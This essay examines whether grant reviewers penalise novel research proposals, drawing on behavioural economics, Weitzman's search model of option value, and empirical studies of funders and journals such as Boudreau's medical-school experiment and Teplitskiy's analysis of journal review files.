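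Bundling works less well when projects can fail together. A hundred projects that rely on the same mistaken theory amount to one large bet. An unknown base rate causes a similar problem, as the last row of the table shows. If the success rate for this kind of idea is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, a single idea still has a 10% chance of success. But the bundle's chance of losing money more than triples, because a low rate would hurt every project at once. Backing many novel projects therefore protects a funder against bad luck much better than against misjudging how often novel projects succeed.

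Kahneman and Lovallo also described an error in the opposite direction. People who consider a project in isolation tend to base their forecast on its plan and ignore how similar projects turned out, which makes them too optimistic. In the example, a loss-averse evaluator who puts the chance of success at 14% instead of 10% will still accept the idea, so the two errors cancel out. Correcting only the loss aversion could make decisions worse, because the evaluator would start to accept ideas that seem to have a 7% chance but really have 5%, and those lose money on average.

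It is also unclear what a grant reviewer counts as a loss. A company that spends 2 and gets nothing back is poorer, but a grant panel usually has to spend its budget anyway, and the money isn't the reviewers' own. If reviewers look only at what each project returns, both ideas are worth 3 on average and loss aversion makes no difference. But if they compare each result with the 3 that the familiar project would have returned, a failure counts as a loss of 3, and they value the novel idea at −3.4, even lower than before.

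Wording can affect this choice. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the descriptions mentioned lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the descriptions mentioned deaths, only 22% chose the same program, now described as one in which 400 people would certainly die.

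A program officer could likewise say that a project has a 10% chance of a breakthrough or a 90% chance of failure. A reviewer whose score depends on the wording has made a mistake whatever the true odds are, unless the wording hints at what the officer thinks. The direction of the change in score is harder to predict. In the disease experiment, describing outcomes as losses made people more willing to gamble. Framing produces a novelty penalty only if people describe novel projects differently from familiar ones, for example by dwelling on how the novel ones might fail.

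### Heavier weight on bad news

Reviewers may also give more weight to criticism from colleagues than to praise. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) tested this in two real grant competitions at a US medical school, with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. Evaluators scored a proposal, saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers, and could then revise their own. Compared with evaluators who saw scores in line with their own, those who saw lower scores lowered theirs by 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. The scales had eight points in one competition and nine in the other.

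Part of this asymmetry may come from the design. Evaluators who had given a very high score could not see a higher one, and those who had given a very low score could not see a lower one, so the group shown higher scores and the group shown lower scores differed from the start. When Lane and colleagues looked only at evaluators with middling scores, who could have seen either, the changes were nearly symmetrical, at −0.63 and +0.56. The gap widened again, to −0.91 and +0.51, when they compared different reviews by the same person, but those estimates are less precise.

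Lane and colleagues did not test whether the effect was stronger for novel proposals, but it would still hurt them if reviewers disagreed more about them. Suppose three reviewers give a familiar proposal 5, 5 and 5, and a novel one 8, 5 and 2. After they see each other's scores, the novel proposal's most enthusiastic reviewer lowers their score by 0.76 and its most critical reviewer raises theirs by 0.45. If the third reviewer's score stays the same, the average falls from 5 to 4.9. This small penalty could matter when many proposals are close to the funding line.

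Giving criticism extra weight can be sensible if a low score comes from the one reviewer who spotted a fatal error. Evaluators who saw lower scores looked for problems. One of them cut a score from 5 to 3 after noticing that the applicants hadn't explained how they would control for a confounding factor, something other than the disease that could account for their results. If that flaw was real, the revised score was probably better than the original. But evaluators who saw higher scores didn't search as carefully for strengths they had overlooked. Lane and colleagues did not track what the projects achieved, so nobody knows which set of scores was more accurate.

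Reviewers may also focus on weaknesses before they hear from anyone else. In mock evaluations for *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling asked 605 experienced grant reviewers to score two short proposal summaries. One summary had no weaknesses, and the other had a weakness in the method, in the lead scientist's experience or in both. All the summaries described the work as equally innovative and significant. When a proposal had a weakness, reviewers' opinions of its innovation and significance affected its overall score less.

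Gallo and Schmaling's experiment can't show that risk outweighed promise, because it varied only the proposal's weaknesses. An equally large improvement in its strengths might have raised the score by as much. They also point out that the summaries were more specific about risks. Reviewers read that signs of toxicity in the first stage would prevent the later stages from going ahead, but they were told only that the work had "high potential for translational impact". It is reasonable to give more weight to the more specific statement. Novel proposals may often be more specific about risks than benefits, because it is easier to name the next experiment that could fail than the benefits of a discovery nobody has made yet.

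A clearer sign of error is that reviewers rated the research environment lower when the proposal had a weakness elsewhere, even though the summaries described equally good environments. But the finding that reviewers' risk tolerance did not predict their overall scores is weaker evidence against timidity than it sounds. Gallo and Schmaling measured risk tolerance with a general questionnaire on openness to experience, and a person can be open to new experiences and still be cautious with grant money.

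### Disagreement read as a warning

Novel ideas tend to get mixed reviews, and Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot argued in 2024 that people value these ideas less as a result. According to the University of Utah, they collected 1,088 business pitches from the television program *Shark Tank* and had participants rate how novel the pitches were. Other participants then judged the value of the 250 most novel and the 250 least novel. The writer Erman Misirlisoy reports in *Why New Ideas Are Always Controversial* that opinions of the most novel pitches varied about 7% more than opinions of the least novel, a modest difference.

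Ratings of films at the Sundance festival followed the same pattern, and so did hospitality workers' opinions of 40 sandwiches. But when the researchers asked the workers to imagine a restaurant that specializes in sandwiches no one has tried before, the workers disagreed more about the ordinary ones. Disagreement therefore seems to depend partly on what evaluators compare an idea with. Boudreau and colleagues similarly suspected that experts in their grant experiment misread proposals that went beyond existing knowledge. Johnson told Nautilus that evaluators who disagree may be using different criteria or may lack the right expertise, and recommended that they all use the same checklist. That would probably reduce disagreement, but a poor checklist would lead evaluators to make the same mistakes.

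In the last of the five studies, 401 investors saw a graph of other people's ratings of a product and decided whether to invest in it. The average rating was always the same, but some graphs showed close agreement and others a wide spread. Misirlisoy reports that investors were 18% more likely to invest when the raters agreed.

Whether the investors were wrong depends on how accurate the average rating was. Suppose four reviewers give an idea an average of 8, in a class of ideas that averages 5 and whose true values have a standard deviation of 1. If the reviewers mostly agree, with individual errors of about 1, averaging their ratings halves the error to 0.5. The shrinkage rule then gives the average rating a weight of 0.8, and the best estimate is 7.4. If they disagree more, with errors of about 2, the weight falls to 0.5 and the estimate to 6.5, so an investor is right to value the idea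 0.9 points lower than if the reviewers had mostly agreed.

If the average rating had been 3, however, the estimate would have risen from 3.4 to 4.0. Disagreement should lower the estimate for an idea that looks good and raise it for one that looks poor, so an investor who takes it as a bad sign in both cases is making a mistake. Disagreement also matters less as the number of reviewers grows. With 100 reviewers, the same difference in disagreement would lower the estimate for the idea rated 8 by less than 0.1 points.

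This calculation assumes that disagreement comes from error, but sometimes people want different things. A product that half the reviewers rate 10 and half rate 2 may sell better than one everybody rates 6, since a company only needs enough customers who like it. Scientists can also disagree for good reasons. *Why do reviewers disagree?*, which analyzes 134,000 reviews from four funders, traces most disagreement to how particular reviewers respond to particular applications, and less to some reviewers being harsher than others. Some of this disagreement reflects complementary expertise. If a statistician doubts a proposal's sample size and a biologist admires its hypothesis, both may be right, and a funder could ask for a larger sample instead of rejecting the idea.

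Double counting is a risk here too, because someone who knows an idea is novel may already have allowed for mixed reviews. Only disagreement beyond the normal amount for such a novel idea is new information. That normal amount also justifies only a very small penalty if the *Shark Tank* figures are typical. Raising a single reviewer's error by 7%, from 1 to 1.07, lowers the best estimate for an idea rated 8 from 6.5 to 6.4.

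## The case that a wide spread of outcomes is worth paying for

Evaluators who judge the odds of every idea correctly and feel no unease about failure can still choose badly if they score ideas only by how well they will do on average. Defenders and critics of the novelty penalty usually agree that a score should estimate that average. But a funder that can test ideas cheaply and drop the ones that fail keeps the successes and loses only the cost of the tests on the failures. Economists call the extra value of being able to drop failures option value, and it grows with the spread of the ideas' true values.

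### Searching with the freedom to drop failures

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, describes an organization that needs one new production process and has two candidate technologies. Alpha costs 15 to develop and would save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 to develop and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but would otherwise save nothing. The organization should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, saves more on average (77.5 against 48) and has a much better worst case. A reviewer who scored the two separately would be right to put alpha well ahead for those reasons.

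In Weitzman's version, omega also takes twice as long as alpha, with interest of 10% per period, and it is still better to start with omega. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, leave out the delays and find that starting with omega is worth 78 on average, compared with 75 for starting with alpha. The difference arises because, if the organization starts with omega and it delivers its 240, which happens one time in five, the organization doesn't have to pay 15 for alpha. If it starts with alpha, it will want to try omega whatever alpha turns out to save, so it always pays for both.

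Weitzman's general rule gives each idea a reservation price, z. This is the sure amount that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and paying to test the idea. It solves

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

where c is the cost of the test and X is what the idea turns out to be worth. The right-hand side is the average amount by which X exceeds z, counting zero whenever it falls short. The searcher tests the idea with the highest z first and works down the list. The search ends when the best result so far beats the z of every untested idea. Weitzman proved that no other procedure does better on average, provided the ideas are independent and the searcher will use only one of them.

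Take a novel idea that pays 30 with a probability of 10%, so that it is worth 3 on average, and suppose a test costs 0.5. Then

0.1 × (30 − z) = 0.5, so z = 25

A familiar idea that always pays 5 has a z of only 4.5 at the same test cost. The searcher therefore tries the other idea first, even though its average is lower.

| Idea | Average payoff | z if a test costs 0.5 | z if a test costs 2 | z if a test costs 3 |
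|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Always pays 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Pays 6 half the time | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Pays 30 one time in ten | 3 | 25 | 10 | 0 |

For ideas that either succeed or fail completely, z equals the prize minus c/p, where p is the probability of success. Among ideas with the same expected net gain, the one least likely to succeed has the highest z. How badly an idea fails does not change z, as long as the result stays below z. The novel idea would still have a z of 25 if its failures were worth 4 instead of nothing, because the searcher hopes to find something better than either result.

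The order of testing matters less than the paradox suggests. With a test cost of 0.5, trying the novel idea first is worth 6.55 on average and trying the familiar one first is worth 6.5. Skipping the novel idea leaves only 4.5, so ranking by the average, funding the familiar idea and stopping there is a much bigger mistake than testing the two ideas in the wrong order.

The gain increases with the number of ideas. Ten independent novel ideas give a 65% chance of at least one success. A funder that tests them one at a time, stops at the first success and falls back on the familiar idea if all ten fail will average about 17.9 after paying for the tests. Nine more familiar ideas would add nothing, because each would give the same result of 5.

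Cheap tests also make it less important to know the base rate exactly. If a test costs 0.5, the novel idea is a better first choice than the familiar one when its chance of success is above about 2%. If a test costs 2, that chance must exceed 7.4%, so a reviewer who isn't sure whether it is 5% or 10% can't tell which idea to try first.

### When the argument fails

The novel idea loses its lead once a test costs more than about 2.8, and at a cost of 3 its z is 0. A funder can sometimes avoid this by paying in stages. Suppose it splits the 3 into 0.5 for a pilot study and 2.5 for a main study, and the pilot catches two-thirds of the bad ideas without rejecting any good ones. Then z rises from 0 to 15, because in most cases the funder spends only 0.5. Weitzman's model leaves out staged research, but Beyhaghi and Cai describe later work by Kleinberg and colleagues that extends the rule to cover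 it.

Venture capital firms and DARPA, the US defense research agency, already fund projects this way. But Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, note that the approach suits projects that can start small and have clear milestones. They consider such projects the exception in the natural sciences, where much research needs expensive equipment from the start. Marshall and Warren's ulcer hypothesis was cheap to test, but a hypothesis that can't be tested without a new particle accelerator has little option value, however surprising it is.

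The test must also show what the idea is worth. If it wrongly passes one in ten bad ideas, nearly half of the ideas that pass are bad, and the novel idea's z falls from 25 to about 13. Noise in the result can therefore reduce option value even after the experiment, which is a problem for ideas so new that nobody agrees on what would count as success.

Failures can do harm as well as waste money. If each failed test does damage worth 3, the average cost of testing the novel idea rises from 0.5 to 3.2, which is more than its average payoff. Franzoni and Stephan say a failed project usually costs only its budget, and they mention harm to patients and threats to society as rare exceptions. In a footnote, Weitzman considers an accident that ends the whole search and wipes out every reward. A 10% chance of such an accident would cut the novel idea's z from 25 to 11.6, and a 30% chance would cut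 it below the familiar idea's z.

Independence also matters, because ten novel ideas that will all succeed or all fail depending on one theory still give only a 10% chance of success. The funder at least loses little money, since the first failure shows that the other nine aren't worth testing. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should try an idea earlier if its result would reveal a lot about the others. But when the ideas' results are partly correlated, the best order is very hard to find. Beyhaghi and Cai report a proof that no efficient method can guarantee even a fixed share of what the best preset order would achieve.

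A searcher who gets only one try should usually choose the option with the higher average value. In Weitzman's example, an organization that can develop only one technology should choose alpha. A doctoral student with four years of funding and room for one project is in a similar position, so the familiar idea, worth 4.5 after the test, is a better choice than the novel one, worth 2.5.

The assumption most open to challenge is that only the best result counts. It fits a company that needs one production process, and it roughly fits ten treatments for the same disease, since most patients will take whichever works best. But the benefits of treatments for ten different diseases add up. If a funder can use every result, ten familiar ideas are worth 45 after testing and ten novel ones only 25, so ranking by the average is correct. Real research programs fall between these cases, so the option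 value depends on how much their projects compete to solve the same problem.

A low chance of success has no value in itself, either. An idea that yields 5 one time in ten has a z of 0 even when a test costs only 0.5. Franzoni and Veugelers warn that many risky or novel proposals have no real potential for a breakthrough.

### Sharing the risk

Weitzman's searcher cares only about averages, but most people would pay something to avoid a gamble. In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that governments can largely ignore this kind of risk when evaluating public investments, because they spread it over so many taxpayers that each one's share is negligible.

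Suppose people subtract 0.1 points from a gamble's average for each unit of variance. The novel idea's payoff has an average of 3 and a variance of 81, so one person bearing the whole risk would value it at 3 − 8.1 = −5.1. If 100 people share it equally, each holds a hundredth of the payoff, with a variance of only 0.0081. Together they subtract less than 0.1 and value the idea at about 2.9. Sharing the risk works even for a single project, whereas the loss-averse evaluator needed a bundle of 100 ideas to find the gamble acceptable.

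Risk spreading supports a more modest conclusion than option value does. It gives a large funder reason to stop marking projects down for uncertainty, but no reason to prefer an average of 3 to a sure 5. The argument is also weaker if the project would fail when taxpayers are poorer for other reasons.

Panels that judge proposals one by one cannot hedge risk across projects, but Franzoni and Veugelers also see difficulties with managing grants as a portfolio. Someone has to work out whether projects in very different fields are likely to fail together, and a good proposal might be rejected just to balance the portfolio.

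An individual scientist can't spread risk as widely as the scientific community can. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) assumes that the community, because of its size, can tolerate more risk than an individual researcher.

### What a single score hides

Even a funder that wants to use option value may lack the information it needs. Franzoni and Stephan argue that review forms often ask for a project's impact as a single number, which combines how valuable a result would be with how likely it is. Franzoni and Veugelers explain that a reviewer who sees a small chance of a breakthrough will give a low score on a scale from 1 to 6, so the funder can't distinguish the project from one that will almost certainly produce something minor.

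The last three ideas in the table are all worth 3 on average, so an accurate reviewer would give them the same score. With a test cost of 0.5, their reservation prices are 2.5, 5 and 25, but no funder could work that out from the scores. A single score can also hide disagreement between reviewers. If one reviewer expects a 50% chance of a result worth 6 and another expects a 10% chance of a result worth 30, both will write down 3.

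Franzoni and Stephan propose an approach based on subjective expected utility, in which reviewers judge the value of a project's possible outcomes separately from the probability of reaching them. Some of these judgments would be difficult, because few people can reliably tell a 10% chance of success from a 1% chance. With a prize of 30 and a test cost of 0.5, a project with a 10% chance is an excellent bet, while one with a 1% chance isn't worth testing.

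Separate scores would also reward applicants more for exaggerating. If an applicant persuades the reviewers that the novel idea's prize is 40 instead of 30, its average rises by 1 but its reservation price rises by 10. The optimizer's curse gets worse in the same way, so a funder would have to shrink estimates of the prize at least as strongly as reviewers should shrink ordinary scores.

### Whether divided reviewers are a good sign

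Some reformers look for option value in the scores that funders already have, because when a panel is split, one reviewer may have seen a large potential benefit that the others missed. Carson and colleagues asked whether scientists would use disagreement in this way. They recruited 313 biomedical researchers who had held NIH grants and showed each of them four sets of four real project titles, with abstracts they could click to read. Each project came with thirty scores from imaginary reviewers, along with the average and spread of those scores. The scientists ranked the projects by how much they wanted to fund them.

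The people choosing projects cared most about the average reviewer score. Raising it by one standard deviation made a project 18 percentage points more likely to be chosen. But among projects with the same average, they preferred those that reviewers disagreed on more. Raising the variance by one standard deviation added 1.8 percentage points. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower, on a nine-point scale, for one extra unit of variance.

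They did not favor panels that split into two opposing camps, and a very low score hurt a project about as much as a very high score helped it. Scientists whose own research was close to the project had a stronger preference for disagreement, while those furthest away had almost none. This counts against the idea that experts are the most timid judges. It also fits the shrinkage argument, since people who know a field can better guess whether a disagreement comes from error or from promise.

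In a second experiment, another 250 scientists chose four projects out of ten and then learned that the budget had changed. When they had to drop one, they tended to choose a project with more disagreement than those they kept. When they could add one, disagreement had no clear effect on their choice.

Carson and colleagues estimate that ranking projects by these preferences, instead of by average score alone, would reverse only about 5% of funding decisions, or about 10% using the preferences of the closest experts. The preferences come from people who apply for grants, only about 9% of those contacted took part, and no money was at stake. Because the researchers assigned the scores at random, the experiment could not show whether divided reviews predict better science.

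A golden ticket lets one reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would turn down. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used one since 2017. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) studied 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024 and asked which ones the conference should have accepted if it had 10% more places. Wang compared several selection rules with a random draw, judging each by how often other researchers cited the chosen papers over the next two years.

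| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Average citation percentile compared with a random draw | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | +4.1 to +8.7 |
| Most disagreement among reviewers | +1.9 | −0.3 to +4.3 |
| One unusually strong supporter | −1.1 | −3.6 to +1.0 |

The plain average did best, and relying on a lone enthusiast did no better than chance. Wang also cites a study of 49 journals in which reviewers disagreed about equally over novel and conventional papers, so rewarding disagreement may not favor novel work.

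These results weaken the case for golden tickets, but not the argument from option value. Wang measured average citations, and option value depends on rare, very large successes. A rule could do no better than chance on average and still pick more of the few papers that matter most. Wang acknowledges this, and adds that a reviewer with only one ticket may know something that isn't reflected in the scores. Wang also found no citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers. At ARPA-E, the US agency for advanced energy research, program directors who are free to choose favor proposals that divide reviewers. According to Wang, a 2024 study found no significant loss in short-term performance, which is encouraging but, again, is little evidence about breakthroughs.

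### Why review before the work favors safe questions

Reviewers who want surprising results and reason soundly can also be cautious. Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, compare review of finished papers with review of proposals. They assume that scientists value an experiment by how much it changes people's beliefs. Before anyone runs the experiment, its expected value is the sum of each possible result's probability times the change in belief it would cause, so the value depends on whose probabilities are used.

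Suppose a scientist is 90% sure that a claim is true, much as Marshall was convinced about his bacterium, while everyone else puts the chance at 20%. An experiment can settle the matter. One of the measures that Gross and Bergstrom use is the squared distance between a person's earlier belief and the truth. If the claim proves true, the others' beliefs move from 0.2 to 1, a change worth 0.8² = 0.64. If it proves false, the change is worth only 0.2² = 0.04. The scientist and the grant reviewers agree on these values but expect different results:

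Scientist: 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.58

Reviewers: 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16

By contrast, settling a question on which everyone puts the odds at fifty-fifty is worth 0.25 to both. A scientist seeking publication will choose the first experiment, because journal reviewers see its result before judging it, while a scientist who needs a grant has to propose the second. Proposals therefore tend to be more cautious than the work in leading journals, even if no reviewer dislikes novelty or risk.

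The reviewers in the model may be right. If claims like this one prove true 20% of the time, 0.16 is the correct value and the scientist is overconfident. The reviewers' caution harms science only if scientists' private convictions contain information that their proposals can't convey. Gross and Bergstrom present the model as a description of incentives, and they assume that the competing questions are equally important and that everyone agrees on how to read the evidence. In practice some questions matter more than others, so a possible treatment for a deadly disease may deserve a test even when nearly everyone expects it to fail.

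Reviewers' ratings can also depend on whether funders ask them to consider what their colleagues would learn. Gross and Bergstrom imagine an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars, in a field where 70% of scientists are virtually certain there isn't and 30% are virtually certain there is. They assign a value of 1 to changing a scientist's mind and 0 to confirming what the scientist already thinks. Reviewers who consider only what they themselves would learn value the experiment at 0, since each expects to be proved right, and so would not fund it even though it would settle the dispute. If they consider what their colleagues would learn, the 70% value it at 0.3 and the 30% value it at 0.7, for an average of 0.42. Gross and Bergstrom suggest that panel discussions may help by showing reviewers how divided their field is.

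Funders also tend to judge high-risk programs by how often their projects succeed. Bergstrom told the journalist George Musser about a document in which the European Research Council boasted that 80% of the projects in a program for high-risk research had produced major advances (Musser (2026), in *Risky Business*). If the figure is right, either the projects weren't very risky or the council defined "major advance" loosely.

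### Why scientists play safe even when science loses

Gross and Bergstrom (2024) ask why scientists don't reward each other for taking risks. They assume that the scientific community can see what researchers discover but not how hard they worked or how bold their projects were. In their model, riskier projects are more likely to produce nothing publishable but lead to more valuable results when they work. Researchers dislike effort and dislike gambling with their livelihoods. The community sets the rewards to suit its own members, within a budget that grows with the value of what they discover.

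In the paper's numerical example, a scientist who works as hard as possible has a project that fails with probability r and is worth r on average if it succeeds. The scientist's average output is therefore r × (1 − r), which is highest, at 0.25, when r = 0.5 and half of all projects fail.

If the community could see effort and risk, it would pay everyone who took on such a project the same 0.25, whether or not the project succeeded. But it can't see them, so equal pay would give nobody a reason to work. Suppose it instead pays 0.5 for each publication and nothing for a failure, which costs the same if everyone keeps choosing r = 0.5. This gives scientists a reason to work, but also a reason to avoid risk. By lowering r to 0.1, a hard-working scientist raises the chance of getting paid from 50% to 90%, while average output drops from 0.25 to 0.09.

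The community can restore the incentive to take risks by rewarding major discoveries much more than minor ones. But some researchers would then work hard and get little or nothing, so the community settles for more even rewards and safer projects. In the example, its output is about 0.203, nearly a fifth below the maximum of 0.25. A planner who cared mainly about discoveries could reach that maximum, but the scientists would be worse off.

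The problem arises because a failed project could result from either boldness or laziness. In the model, making effort visible would remove the distortion, even if risk stayed hidden. That is hard in practice, and Bergstrom told Musser that he wouldn't want anyone counting his hours.

Gross and Bergstrom prove that risk-taking falls below its most productive level when effort affects only the chance of a publishable result. They give a numerical example but no general proof for the more realistic case in which effort also improves the result. They also assume that all scientists are alike and that each does a single project. A scientist who can combine a risky project with a few safe ones faces less danger, so the real shortfall in risk-taking could be smaller.

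Some evidence fits the model. Franzoni and Veugelers cite research showing that scholars produce more novel work and move further from their earlier topics after they get tenure, when they can no longer lose their jobs over a failed project.

Insecurity can instead encourage risk-taking when the competition is fierce enough. If a permanent job requires a result worth more than 10, a familiar project that always produces a result worth 5 gives a young scientist no chance, while the novel one gives a 10% chance. Bergstrom told Musser that he used to advise graduate students to play it safe, until one replied that the odds of getting an academic job were now so poor that it made sense to gamble.

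## Where a novelty penalty has been measured and where it has not

Researchers who looked for a novelty penalty have not always found one, although the arguments so far assume it exists. Reviewers at a US medical school marked down the most novel proposals, while editors at 49 journals accepted the most novel papers more often than the least novel ones. Most studies of grant funders report a penalty, though often a small or uncertain one. Much of the disagreement arises because some evaluators judged plans and others judged finished work, and because some researchers measured the novelty of the applicant instead of the idea.

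### Plans

Boudreau and colleagues' medical-school experiment is the most carefully controlled study of proposals. The school asked for new hypotheses about diseases of the hormone system and received 150 proposals, each by a single author and about six pages long. Each of 142 faculty members rated the likely impact of 15 randomly chosen proposals on a scale of 1 to 10, for a total of 2,130 scores. The evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or what anyone else thought of it, so neither reputation nor discussion could affect the scores.

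Random assignment kept the novel proposals from going to stricter evaluators, but it could not make novel and familiar proposals equally good, because novelty is part of the proposal itself. The researchers therefore adjusted for each proposal's topic and length and its author's publications and citations. They had that information for only 689 of the scores, all for proposals from inside the university.

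After these adjustments, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, give or take about 1.3 points, which is a large gap when the average score is 5.7. But the university's own staff submitted only 72 proposals. Because novelty differs only between proposals, the estimate is based on at most 72 ideas, no matter how many people scored each one.

The straight-line estimate also leaves out a curve in the relationship. Scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals, and the drop came mainly from the most novel fifth. In a working-paper version, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues reported that an increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's ranking by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150.

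Other evaluators also seem to prefer moderate novelty to very low or very high novelty. Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues studied panels that choose research and development projects at a professional service firm, and found that projects of intermediate novelty received the largest share of the funding they requested. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a study in which the NIH was more likely to fund projects built on ideas 7 to 10 years old than projects built on older or newer ones.

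Boudreau and colleagues think their evaluators misread the most novel ideas because experts interpret new ideas with mental models built from old ones. They call this bounded rationality, meaning that people reason with limited knowledge and attention. They also tested two rival explanations. If evaluators were protecting their own research, they should have reacted most strongly to novel proposals close to their own work, but they didn't. If ignorance made evaluators cautious, those from distant fields should have given lower scores. Instead, scores rose by about a point from the closest evaluators to the most distant. Although specialists gave lower scores overall, they penalized novelty no more than outsiders did.

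The researchers could not rule out a third explanation, that the most novel proposals really did have worse prospects, but they offer an argument against it. If novel proposals vary more in merit, as citation studies suggest, accurate evaluators should give them more varied scores. Yet the scores of the most novel fifth were no more spread out than those of the other proposals.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because evaluators who shrink their impressions can produce the same pattern. With the numbers from the earlier worked example, their final scores for the same idea will typically differ from the group's average by 0.4 points when it is novel (an error of 2 with a weight of 0.2) and by 0.5 when it is familiar (an error of 1 with a weight of 0.5). The evaluators are much less certain about the novel idea, but their scores don't show it. (If the merit of novel ideas also varied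 twice as much, the 0.4 would become a full point, so the argument keeps some of its force.)

The even spread of scores also seems to conflict with Johnson and Proudfoot's finding that people disagree more about novel ideas, but the conflict may be small. The medical-school estimate is imprecise: it is consistent with anything from half as much disagreement over the most novel proposals to about 12% more, so it does not rule out the modest difference found among the *Shark Tank* pitches.

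### Finished papers

*Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite at journals. It analyzed the review files of about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to two leading biology journals, *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 47 physics journals. Editors accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points. That is a substantial advantage given the average acceptance rate of 32%.

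The way they measured novelty helps explain the contrast with the medical school. For every pair of journals that a manuscript cites, they calculated how often other papers cite the two together, compared with chance. They sorted the pairs from most to least unusual. The pair a tenth of the way down the list determines the manuscript's novelty, and the pair in the middle determines its conventionality.

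A paper that cites eight physics journals and two ecology journals has 45 possible journal pairs, 16 of which combine the two fields. When the pairs are ranked from most to least unusual, the pair a tenth of the way down is unusual and the middle pair is ordinary, so the paper counts as both novel and conventional. If it cited five journals from each field, 25 of the 45 pairs would combine the fields, and even the middle pair would be unusual.

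Editors favored papers of the first kind. They accepted the most conventional fifth 19.9 percentage points more often than the least conventional fifth, more than three times the advantage for novelty. The exception was *Cell*, whose editors preferred less conventional papers. The medical-school measure is the share of all keyword pairs that are new, so a proposal can score near the top only if many of its pairs are new. The two results may therefore agree more than they seem to. Evaluators may welcome a few strange combinations in a familiar setting but resist work that is strange throughout.

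Papers also did worse when they cited an unusually wide range of journals for the length of their reference lists, by 4.6 points for each standard deviation increase in this breadth. A study of more than 18,000 proposals to the Australian Research Council similarly found that more interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to win funding. If a study treats novelty and breadth as the same thing, what looks like a penalty for novelty may therefore be a penalty for breadth.

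Some of the journals' apparent preference for novelty could come from missing data. Teplitskiy and colleagues took most reference lists from published versions, so they had to leave out rejected papers they could not trace to a later publication. At *Cell*, about half the rejected papers were missing, and the physics sample shrank from 44,350 submissions to 6,785.

Suppose that editors accept 20 of 100 familiar papers and 20 of 100 novel ones. The researchers trace all the accepted papers, but only 40 of the 80 rejected familiar papers and 32 of the 80 rejected novel ones. Fewer of the novel papers can be traced because they are less likely to be published in another journal. The acceptance rate will appear to be 33% for familiar papers and 38% for novel ones, although the editors accepted both at the same rate. If rejected novel papers were easier to trace than familiar ones, novel papers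 would appear to have the lower acceptance rate.

Teplitskiy and colleagues doubt that the missing papers matter much. They had both the original and published versions of 2,778 submissions to *Cell*, and novelty at submission also predicted acceptance. But that check mainly shows that revisions didn't distort the measure, and it still leaves out papers that never appeared anywhere.

Even if journal reviewers do prefer novel papers, that doesn't contradict a penalty on novel proposals. Journal reviewers can see the results, which by Gross and Bergstrom's argument makes surprising claims more attractive to them. Most failed projects also never reach them. Suppose that 100 familiar projects produce 80 publishable papers and 100 novel projects produce 40 of equal quality. A grant reviewer should rate the novel projects lower, but a journal reviewer has no reason to rate the novel papers lower.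 The novel papers in the sample did not look worse than the rest by citations. They received slightly more in their first year, and the smaller set of five-year figures was inconclusive.

### Reviewers, editors and panels

The journals' preference for novelty came mostly from editors. Overall, outside reviewers recommended novel and familiar papers about equally often, although those at the physics journals leaned towards novel ones. Editors sent the most novel fifth of papers out for review 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Among papers with equally favorable reviews, they accepted the most novel 7 points more often than the least novel. At *Cell*, the difference in final decisions was 18 points.

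Editors have good reasons to favor novelty. A journal publishes many papers, so one famous result can make up for several that nobody reads, and the editor gets some of the credit. A reviewer who recommends a strange paper gains little if it succeeds. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that editors choose novel papers because they want impact.

Franzoni and Veugelers describe a 2026 study by Feliciani, Christensen, Walsh and Franzoni that covers ten years of funding decisions at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder. Reviewers first scored each proposal on their own, and a panel then met to recommend winners. The reviewers gave novel and familiar proposals similar scores on average, but the panels were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to fund a novel proposal than a familiar one with the same average score and budget in the same call.

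The average funding rate was 21.4%, so novel proposals won roughly one-twelfth fewer grants than they would have without the penalty. Like the medical-school researchers, Feliciani and colleagues identified novel proposals by their medical keywords, so a difference in the type of measure can't explain why one group of individual reviewers penalized novelty and the other didn't.

The panel meeting is an obvious possible source of the penalty, since colleagues' criticism may count for more than their praise and panels tend to look for consensus. Wang cites research on a large set of panels in which discussion moved about one application in ten across a likely funding line, more often down than up. A penalty of 2 in 100 is small by comparison, and a slight difference in which applications the discussion moves would be enough to produce it.

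Shrinkage could also produce this pattern without any bias. If Novo Nordisk's reviewers reported their raw impressions and the panels then pulled novel proposals' scores more strongly toward the average, novel proposals would get the same average scores but win fewer grants, which is what happened. Shrinkage would also make panels favor novel proposals over conventional ones with equally poor scores, while a dislike of novelty would not. But that difference would be hard to detect, because a funder that rejects nearly four in five proposals funds few with poor scores, whether novel or conventional.

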